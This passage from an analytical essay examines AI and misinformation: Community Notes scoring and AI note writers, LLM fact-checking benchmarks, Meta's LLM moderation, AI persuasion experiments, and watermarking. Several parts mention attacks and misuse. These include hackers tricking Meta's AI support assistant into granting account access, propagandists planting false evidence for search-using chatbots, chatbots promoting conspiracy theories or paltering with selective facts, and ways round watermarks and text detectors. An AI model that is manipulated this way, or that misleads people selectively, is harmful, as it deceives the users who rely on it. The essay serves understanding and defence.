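- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The software finds the numbers that best fit the ratings, without any information about which raters are on the left or right. Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar values of *f*ᵤ. Li and Bakker explain that, in practice, these values are negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones. X shows a note to everyone once its score reaches a threshold, long set at 0.40.

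Suppose μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.4 for every rater, and that *f*ᵤ is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones. Ninety left-leaning raters all call note A helpful, and ten right-leaning raters all call it unhelpful. The numbers then have to satisfy two equations:

- for the left, 0.4 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1
- for the right, 0.4 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0

Adding them gives 2*i*ₙ = 0.2, so the score is 0.1 and the slant is −0.5. Note B gets 50 ratings from each side, and 80% of the raters on each side call it helpful, so it has no slant and its score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

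| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Overall share | Score | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.1 | No |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.4 | Yes |

Note A is more popular, but the slant explains its popularity, so little is left for the score.

The real calculation also includes a penalty that pulls the numbers towards zero, so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score. For a note without slant whose *n* ratings average *d* above the baseline, the software picks the score that minimises *n*(*d* − *i*ₙ)² + λ*i*ₙ², where λ is the strength of the penalty. The answer is:

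*i*ₙ = *nd* / (*n* + λ)

If *d* = 0.45 and λ is 5 (an invented value), a note with 51 ratings scores 0.41 and X shows it, but a note with 22 ratings scores 0.37 and X does not. In Li and Bakker's study, the median number of ratings was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes, so X could show one note but not an equally good one that arrived late.

The score measures acceptance across camps, not truth. A true correction that one side refuses to accept will look like note A. The notes that do get through seem accurate, at least on one subject. A 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of notes about Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. Those notes were written before X admitted AI writers.

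### AI notes against human notes

Li and Bakker's field study ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It compared 1,614 notes by their LLM with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Only 13% of the LLM's notes were shown, compared with 18% of the human notes, but this difference is hard to interpret because 66% of the human notes on posts with both kinds came before the LLM's note.

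To get around this, Li and Bakker modelled each rating based on the rater's viewpoint and whether an LLM wrote the note, allowing for generous raters and for notes that everyone likes. For a rater in the political centre, LLM-written notes scored 0.104 higher than human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

They conclude that LLM notes did better across the political spectrum. LLM notes did receive a higher average share of "helpful" ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, but the gain was uneven. In the version of the model that sorts raters into those groups, the LLM's advantage was 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right. The main model also implies that strongly right-leaning raters (viewpoint above about 0.55) slightly preferred human notes, but this result is weak because a curve fitted to all raters can be unreliable at its ends.

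The choice of sources may partly explain this. The LLM cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%. Human writers cited them in 1.6% and 1.1%, and linked most often to X itself. Right-leaning raters may trust those outlets less, though the study didn't test this.

The LLM notes' advantage looks smaller in a simpler comparison of the ratings that the same person gave to an LLM note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases, the LLM note did better in 15.8%, and the human note did better in 13.2%. A cheap system built from two small models therefore seems to have written notes about as good as those of X's volunteers, and perhaps a little better. Few people in 2017 would have forecast that, and newer models would presumably increase the LLM's lead.

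Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. Among critical ratings, they marked LLM notes as "not needed" more often than human ones (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the LLM had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. They called both kinds of note incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance). These are raters' opinions, and no professionals checked the notes' accuracy for the study.

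The LLM's advantage was clearest on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Its searches can't find a reliable source for a video made an hour ago, and it had no tool for examining the pixels. A detector might help with that, but drift and compression still damage detectors more than other tools.

### The AI writer that X runs itself

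X has its own AI writer, the Community Writer, which is much larger than the one from MIT. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, measured its output from 2 to 29 June 2026:

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Ratings used | 22% |
| Notes that X showed publicly | 52% |
| Views of those notes | 55% |

A note from the Community Writer was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as a note from all other writers, human and AI combined. The Community Writer also used about a quarter as many ratings for each note shown. Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator independently reported in May that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes, so the company's own count is believable.

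AI writers receive a post only if users ask for a note on it or show doubt in some other way, such as by replying to ask Grok whether it is true. X sorts these posts into four feeds by the strength of the demand. The smallest feed averages 428 posts a day and the largest 24,389. A single sign of doubt can be enough to put a post in the largest feed.

The Community Writer then works through several steps:

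1. A small model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. In the largest feed it keeps only 17% of them.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X. Each drafts notes or declines to write one. One version has had extra training on Community Notes data.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose links don't support what the note says about a picture or video.
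4. After submission, another model reads the ratings as they arrive and withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

This is a practical answer to the base-rate problem that ruined the precision of detectors, described in "Why high accuracy scores said little". Users raise the share of doubtful posts, and the software then abstains on nearly all posts. Of the 682,889 posts that entered the largest feed over the four weeks, the writer submitted notes on 8,981, and X showed notes on 946.

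People also decide which notes appear. Raters judge AI notes by the same formula as human notes, and the form labels AI notes as such. An AI writer must pass checks on 50 trial notes before it can publish any for rating. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. In each of the four feeds, X showed a note on only 8% to 11% of the posts for which the Community Writer proposed one.

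They have less control over which posts never get a draft note. Since a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it, the first model drops posts that too few people will see. A false post that circulates in a small town's groups may never get a draft, even if several residents ask for one. The largest feed also missed about 27% of the posts on which a human-written note succeeded, and the filter raises the missed share to about 44%.

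Human note writers still matter. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no proposed note from a human and 30% had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues report that human notes often did well on subjects that were changing fast or needed local knowledge. Older detectors failed in these same situations.

The specially trained version of Grok learned from notes that raters had liked, most of the filters predict what raters will like, and the company measures success by what raters liked. If raters started approving of inaccurate notes, say on a false belief that both political camps hold, the system would get worse without any of the company's figures falling. Outsiders can look for this because X publishes the ratings, the scoring software and the Community Writer's code. An accuracy audit of a few hundred AI notes would be more useful than another approval rate.

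Speed has improved since the MIT study. On posts where the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But the typical post was already three hours old when it entered the largest feed, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. If a post already has half the reposts it would get without a note, a 46% cut in the rest lowers its total by only 23%.

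### What search adds to a model

The clearest test of whether search makes the difference comes from CommunityFact, the collection of claims that Singh and colleagues built from helpful Community Notes. They gave ten LLMs the 3,578 most recent claims and asked whether each was true or false. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using macro-F1, which gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one.

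There were 2,246 true claims and 1,332 false ones. A program that called every claim true would have an F1 of 77 on true claims (63% precision, 100% recall) and 0 on false claims, for a macro-F1 of about 39.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first, no search | Searches the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 36.7 | – | – |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 69.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.7 | 61.2 | – |
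| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Without search or reasoning, Ministral and GPT-5-nano did no better than the program that always answers "true". The weakest of the three models with search beat every model that relied on memory. This supports the optimist's main point about drift, because the claims were too recent or too local for most models to know.

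Grok's score rose from 54 to 84, but search may not account for all of the gain, because Grok had already reached 72 when it reasoned without search. Reasoning without evidence doesn't help every model, since the Qwen models did worse when they reasoned first.

Most of the models were small. The seven that couldn't search have between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-5-nano is the smallest of its family, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a lightweight model from 2025. The leading systems of December 2026 would very probably score higher.

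The test was easier than a platform's job in two ways. Singh and colleagues took the claims from notes written in 2025 and ran the models in 2026, when the corrections had been online for months. They acknowledge that once a helpful note exists, most of the checking has already been done. Every claim also came from a post whose note had won over raters who usually disagree, which removes many disputed claims.

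When the researchers also gave the models the links human note-writers had used, Grok gained two points and GPT-5-nano gained one and a half, while Gemini lost a little. Even with the right sources, the best system stayed near 86. Some of the remaining gap comes from the labels, since an audit disputed about a tenth of them, and some must come from how the models read the evidence. Scores also varied by subject and language; Grok with search scored 92 on financial claims in Japanese and 77 on those in French.

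Other experiments test only how well models read evidence, by giving it to them directly. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models 300 claims, each with the evidence that fact-checkers had gathered and some passages about other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model got 186 right. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156, because it declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Asking the smaller model five times and taking a vote raised its total to 196. The sample contained extra claims of the hardest kinds, such as those with conflicting evidence, so these totals are lower than they would be on ordinary claims.

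Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the relevant evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The models should have abstained, but they still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. They may have been answering from memory, which is a problem for a checker that is supposed to show its evidence, even when the answer is correct.

The length of the text a model is given also affects how accurately it checks facts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on yes-or-no verdicts. They were between 61% and 85% accurate when they received only the correct evidence. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers surrounded the evidence with unrelated text, especially when the evidence was in the middle. Web searches also return relevant evidence mixed with unrelated text.

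These open models are all far behind the best of 2026, so their results don't show the limits of what AI can do. The results still matter because a platform that checks millions of posts has a strong reason to use a cheap model, and an expensive model's success doesn't establish how well a cheap one will perform.

### Asking Grok directly

Many users skip Community Notes and ask Grok under the post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted more than 1.6 million English-language requests on X for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The Grok answers that users saw on X agreed with professional fact-checkers less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Versions of Grok that developers can call directly agreed with the professionals more often, so some of the gap seems to come from how X set up the public bot.

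Similar Grok models write both notes and replies on X. A note must pass several filters and win approval from raters in both political camps before the public sees it, whereas a reply appears at once, unchecked. Singh and colleagues point out that everyone in the conversation can see a wrong reply, which can prolong the falsehood. Grok's false statements about the footage of the devastated school in Minab were replies of this kind.

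Grok's errors can also get into notes written by people. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of the human notes in their sample cited Grok as a source. When a volunteer believes Grok's answer and links to it, the note uses an unchecked AI reply as evidence.

Trust in the replies depends on politics as well. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues, AI fact-checks moved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently once they knew the answer came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. People's opinions of a well-known owner carry over to its fact-checker, much as they did with PolitiFact and the Washington Post.

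Chatbots look worse in audits than on benchmarks. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of tests, up from 18% a year earlier. This increase alone does not show that they got worse at telling true from false, because the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero and correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%.

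| NewsGuard's tests | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |

Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share that got false answers rose from 26% to 35%. The chatbots had started answering questions about recent news, which they used to refuse, and did worse on those than on the rest. NewsGuard attributed much of this to web search, because chatbots found and repeated false stories that propagandists had filled obscure sites with.

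Search fixes one old problem but gives opponents a new way to attack. They had to disguise a post to get it past a trained detector, but with an LLM that searches, they can leave the post unchanged and plant evidence for the model to find. This is still adversarial adaptation, and it probably works best on new or obscure claims, where few reliable sources compete with the planted ones.

NewsGuard's 35% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary questions, because some of its prompts deliberately push the chatbot towards a falsehood, as a propagandist would. The company also sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that they need it, and the test is more than a year old. Even so, it shows that models can score high on claims with settled corrections and still make frequent errors on claims that are spreading.

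### Meta's move to LLM review

Meta's change is larger than X's and much harder to inspect. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors, who do much of its human review. It reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. It also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

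A smaller number on the same list is probably more informative. When Meta tested one of the systems more broadly, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. That is a real gain on a platform that showed billions of scam ads a day, but it is far from the doubling in the narrower test. By November, Meta was also reporting modest average figures, with its AI making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations. Such a decline is unsurprising because early tests usually come from the tasks that suit a system best.

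Meta said in March that the change would take "the next few years" and that it would deploy the systems once they consistently outperformed existing methods. It moved much faster, and in June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of the requests for human review. Accounts of that report differ on Meta's next step. Hutchinson's headline refers to replacing 90% of review staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes cutting the review workload by more than 90% for specific content formats. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), also gives the narrower version. It attributes the figures to four people familiar with the plans and adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

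*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that staff complained to The Guardian in November that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that break no rule. Some teams had shrunk by a third or a half, and one employee who tried to reach colleagues about a problem found that their teams no longer existed. Meta responded by citing its 13% and 10% figures and said that claims of enforcement based on politics were baseless.

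These accounts can be reconciled. Suppose people made 100 mistakes in every 10,000 reviews. An AI that made 13% fewer would make 87. But AI reviews are cheap, and if Meta used them to check 20,000 posts, the AI would make 174 mistakes. The company could then truthfully report a lower error rate while its remaining staff saw more wrongful removals than before. The AI could also have a lower average error rate than people while doing much better in English and worse in Amharic. Meta hasn't published how it defines a mistake, who judged the test cases, or how the results break down by language.

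Zuckerberg forecast in 2018 that tools would handle some of the linguistic nuances of hate speech by April 2028 at the latest. Meta's figures suggest he may be right on average, but the staff complaints suggest that the tools are weakest in the non-English languages that most of Facebook's users use. That deadline is sixteen months away.

There is little outside evidence of wrongful removals. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous monthly rate. But the count depends on people reporting their cases to the group, and more people may have learned to do so. It also covers a few hundred accounts on platforms with billions of users, and two of the six months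 in 2026 came before Meta's announcement. The increase is a reason to examine the system more closely, but it doesn't show how often the system makes mistakes.

Incentives have changed direction here without going away. In the advertising cases, Meta gained by leaving a good detector unused. Now it can gain by using an AI reviewer before it is good enough. Replacing a person pays when the saving on each review exceeds the cost to Meta of any extra mistakes:

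*s* > *e* × *C*

Here *s* is the saving per review, *e* is the increase in the error rate and *C* is what a mistake costs the company. With invented figures of 50 cents for *s* and $5 for *C*, the switch would save the company money even if the AI made nine more mistakes per hundred reviews. A user who loses a business page may lose thousands of dollars, but *C* includes very little of that loss. If Meta's figures are right, its AI makes fewer mistakes, so on average the company's savings don't conflict with users' interests. They still could in any language or subject where the AI does worse.

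Attackers have also exploited Meta's AI. The March announcement introduced an AI support assistant that can reset passwords and help people who are locked out of their accounts. Hutchinson reported that by June hackers had tricked the assistant into giving them access to other people's accounts, affecting about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Tricking an LLM that can act on accounts lets attackers do more than cause a wrong label, which was all they could do by fooling a trained detector.

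Appeals are the usual way to discover mistakes, and Meta said in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But in July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users whose accounts Meta's AI had deleted by mistake often could appeal only through more AI. If the second system resembles the first, it is likely to make some of the same errors, and Meta's statistics may then count wrongly upheld bans as correct decisions.

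## Can AI protect people from manipulation by AI?

Unlike users whose accounts Meta's AI deletes by mistake, people who are manipulated may never find out, so they have nothing to report or appeal. Researchers and technology companies have proposed several ways AI could protect people from manipulation, and the companies have already made promises about some of them.

### Manipulation without a false claim

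AI-enabled manipulation is the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour by deceptive or covert means. The deception may be about who is speaking or why, even when every stated fact is correct.

Suppose a gas supplier secretly pays a chatbot's owner to put customers off heat pumps. When users ask how to lower their heating bills, the chatbot mentions that heat pumps cost more to install than boilers and lose efficiency in very cold weather. It leaves out that they use much less energy over a year. A fact-checker would pass both statements because they are true. But users would have treated the advice differently if they had known about the payment.

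Even a very persuasive argument isn't manipulation if people know who is arguing and for what. Experiments on persuasion therefore show what a manipulator could do with AI, but not how often anyone does it.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an LLM that argued for or against it. In one experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. A separate AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracy theories as false, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The model had picked out suggestive facts and left out their context, a technique known as paltering. A detector of false claims would flag very little in those conversations.

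### How persuasive AI is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 43 of them later returned and practised against the AI that had out-persuaded them.

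| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI probably won because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

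The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking with the AI increased it by 21 pence.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

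But when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. And all these experiments recruited people to talk with a persuader, which few people would do unprompted.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A broader three-question measure did show a small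 shift. Other participants used an unaltered chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert method failed mainly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the chatbot mention the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create openings. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who had more of these conversations didn't change their minds more.

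The gap between 1 and 21 points is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers measured the 21 points minutes after the conversation, before the effect could fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect on the three-question measure was about three times its overall size, but still less than a third of the open effect.

The average effect on a population is the share of people who have the conversation times its average effect on them. If 5% of voters chose to argue with a chatbot about basic income, and each moved as much as the participants did, the average shift would be 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point. That equals the effect of the covert campaign, but the actual shift would probably be smaller because people who seek out political arguments tend to be harder to move.

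A determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot than Velez and colleagues did, because it could train the model itself to persuade, while they only changed the chatbot's instructions. But users rated even their restrained version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Counts of harmful AI content are also mixed. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classes 94 of them as substantively false or misleading. But only 46 of the 112 had substantive potential to cause a specific harm, such as financial loss, abuse or unrest, so at least 48 were false or misleading but had little or no such potential. The items were selected examples, so these proportions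 may not hold for AI content in general. The researchers also judged potential for harm, which is easier to establish than actual harm.

The share of AI-made false content is growing, or at least fact-checkers are spending more time on it. Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that such content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity now checks. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid, an expert on faked media, estimated that half of widely viewed online content is fake. That is one expert's estimate, and "fake" can include a lot that fools nobody or does no damage.

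### AI advisers that correct beliefs

The case for AI advisers rests on the same persuasive ability that makes AI manipulation a concern. A chatbot can produce dozens of relevant facts in 15 minutes and use them to correct a false belief. It can also respond to a person's particular reasons for believing something, while a published fact-check has to address everyone at once.

The most impressive evidence comes from breaking news, where the older detectors had no information to work with. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who already suspected a conspiracy, one after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each was run within eleven days of the event. A conversation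 with an LLM lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat on another subject, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives, so the model relied less on evidence, asked more questions, and more often pointed out how much was still unknown.

Two months after the Trump conversations, people who had talked to the LLM were less likely to believe that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

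A chatbot can raise belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it can lower it. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard version did about the same. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

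Some of the results favour the defenders. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Telling the chatbots to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading one's effect by about two thirds and left the honest one about as effective as before. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when the researchers told it to argue for it. People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. The honest conversations made them much less willing to post in support of a conspiracy theory, while the misleading ones had little effect on what they would post.

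These safeguards protect people who talk to a careful company's chatbot. A manipulator can use a different chatbot, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories in at least 88% of the conversations in which the researchers asked them to. The corrections worked partly because the researchers gave them to every misled participant immediately. Outside an experiment, someone newly convinced of a conspiracy theory has little reason to ask another chatbot to argue against it.

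The experiments on correcting beliefs also share a weakness with the old detector benchmarks. Velez and colleagues report that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Those trials used the same kind of arranged conversation that moved views on basic income ten times as much as ordinary use did. If persuasion shrinks that much outside the laboratory, correction probably does too.

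An AI adviser can also be wrong without anyone intending it. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake videos made with Sora, OpenAI's own video generator. Grok described one such video as genuine because it supposedly came from a news programme called "Sora News". Full Fact has been asking leading chatbots about claims it is about to publish on, and found that they described a fake council poster and AI-made political banners as genuine. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots rarely disclosed that they could not detect AI-made video. Because people are poor at noticing inaccurate claims in a conversation, such errors are likely to go unchallenged.

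A much simpler defence is to warn people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning that people can instruct LLMs to persuade and that LLMs may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the LLM's effect on their beliefs by about half, without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general. This defence doesn't require anyone to detect manipulation, but the warning applies equally to honest chatbots, so it would presumably weaken helpful corrections too.

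### Finding networks of AI accounts

A single manipulator who doesn't control a popular chatbot can still use an LLM to run hundreds of social media accounts that argue with strangers and agree with each other. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

Advocates of using AI to detect such networks have a good argument that it avoids a problem with fact-checking, since a platform can establish that one operator secretly controls the accounts without anyone having to agree on whether the posts are true. Platforms can also use software to search data that outsiders don't have, such as phone numbers, devices, internet connections and the times when accounts are active, for groups of accounts that resemble each other more than strangers' accounts would. Facebook's AI was reasonably good at removing fake accounts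 in the years when it was failing at false news.

Copied text used to be one of the best clues that accounts were working together, but LLMs have weakened it. Forty accounts that post the same sentence are easy to find, but an LLM can write forty versions in different voices. Investigators can instead look for signs that a machine wrote the posts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three leading AI-text detectors on passages by 99 authors and on AI-written text. The Decoder reported that the detectors were almost flawless on ordinary AI text, but missed up to one in five passages when the LLM had copied a particular author's style from five samples. Epoch AI tested no other way of evading detection.

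A detector that is unreliable on single posts can still identify AI accounts, because an account has many posts. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the posts that an AI writes in a borrowed style and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. If 1% of posts come from AI accounts, fewer than half of the posts it flags are AI-written. But over 50 posts, an AI account would collect about 40 flags, and a human account would usually collect none or one. A threshold of ten flags would separate the two almost perfectly.

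Real accounts would be harder to separate than this, because the detector's errors on one account's posts resemble each other. If a borrowed style fools the detector once, it will probably fool it again. Social media posts are also short, so the detector has less text to analyze. Many honest people use AI to edit their writing or to write in a second language, and a rule that bans AI-written accounts would ban them too.

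There is little solid evidence of how well platforms detect manipulation networks. Counts of removed networks don't measure the share of all networks that platforms catch, and a program trained on known troll accounts learns to find the kinds of network that people have already found.

The best hope is probably to target the parts of a manipulation campaign that AI doesn't make cheaper. Posts now cost almost nothing to write, but an operator still needs a phone number, an internet connection and some history for each account, and must pay to replace them every time the platform closes one. Spam filters have lasted for the same reason. Asking suspicious accounts to prove who they are would raise the operator's costs further, but it would also expose dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

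### Watermarks and provenance records

A third defence has the makers of AI tools mark what their tools produce. Provenance records and watermarks do this differently.

Content Credentials are provenance records. The program that makes a picture signs the record with a cryptographic key, and the signature covers a hash of the picture, so software can tell if anyone has changed the picture or the record since. But the record is stored as extra data in the file, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and some apps remove it when they save a copy.

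A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, for instance, changes a picture in ways that people can't see but Google's software can recognise. One design for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and the LLM slightly favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. If the LLM picks from them 65% of the time, about 130 would, and fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach that number by chance. If somebody rewrites half the words, the count falls to about 115, which about one human text in 50 would reach.

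The advocates' strongest point is that a maker can add the same mark to the output of each new model, so marks don't drift as detectors' clues do. False alarms can also be very rare, as they are when matching known files. NewsGuard found that Gemini recognised Google's own AI images in all five of its tests, even after NewsGuard removed the visible watermarks. Five tests is very few, but trained detectors often did much worse on pictures that nobody had tried to disguise.

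In May 2024, LinkedIn's head of digital safety said the company was working "so everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video", and Meta and Google made similar statements that year. But in an audit published in October 2025, Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, and the platforms labelled only 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

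Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Nobody was trying to hide anything in these tests, so adaptation by opponents can't explain the failures. Instead, the marks were lost between companies. IPTC, a news industry standards body, explained that Meta AI records an image's origin in a field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't. The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its Content Credentials when downloaded with the official button but lost them when saved with a right-click and "Save as". In a Washington Post test listed in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the credentials on an uploaded video, and only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description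 that viewers had to click to see.

Platforms fail to label AI content partly because they lack the will. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow", referring to a standard for recording where media came from. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to create the standard, said that many platforms read these records but sometimes use them only internally. A platform gains little from a label that makes a popular video less interesting and may annoy the user who posted it.

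The European Union's AI Act now requires makers of AI systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that new systems had to comply from 2 August 2026 and older ones from 2 December. It is too early to know how well they comply. Ball objects that a company can fully comply while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

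Companies have been slow to release public tools for reading the marks. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, noted that Meta and TikTok had recently introduced detectors. But when Indicator checked AI companies in August 2026, seven had no public tool, apparently in breach of the law. Among the rest, only one company's tool recognised all the images its own generator had made.

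Even perfect marks would cover only fakes made with tools that add them, and someone who plans to deceive can use a generator that doesn't, such as an open model with the marking code removed. Suppose 60% of deceptive fakes come from tools that add marks, and half of viewers notice a label when they see one. The best platforms in Indicator's test labelled 67%, so about 20% of people who saw a deceptive fake there would notice a label (0.6 × 0.67 × 0.5). On Instagram, 4% would. The 60% and the 50% are invented, but any realistic figures would leave most viewers without a warning.

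Marks that identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, help least against persuasion by text. A watermark in a chatbot's advice about heat pumps would show that a chatbot wrote it, which the user already knows.

### The argument from history

Sceptics can make a general argument against trusting any of these defences too much:

1. Earlier forecasts that AI would solve misinformation missed because content drifted and opponents adapted, people disputed the labels, and platforms had reasons not to use the tools.
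2. The same causes act on the new defences.
3. Confident forecasts about the new defences therefore deserve a discount.

This table shows how the argument applies to each defence. The second column shows whether there is a comparable past failure, and the others show how strongly each cause of past failures affects the defence now.

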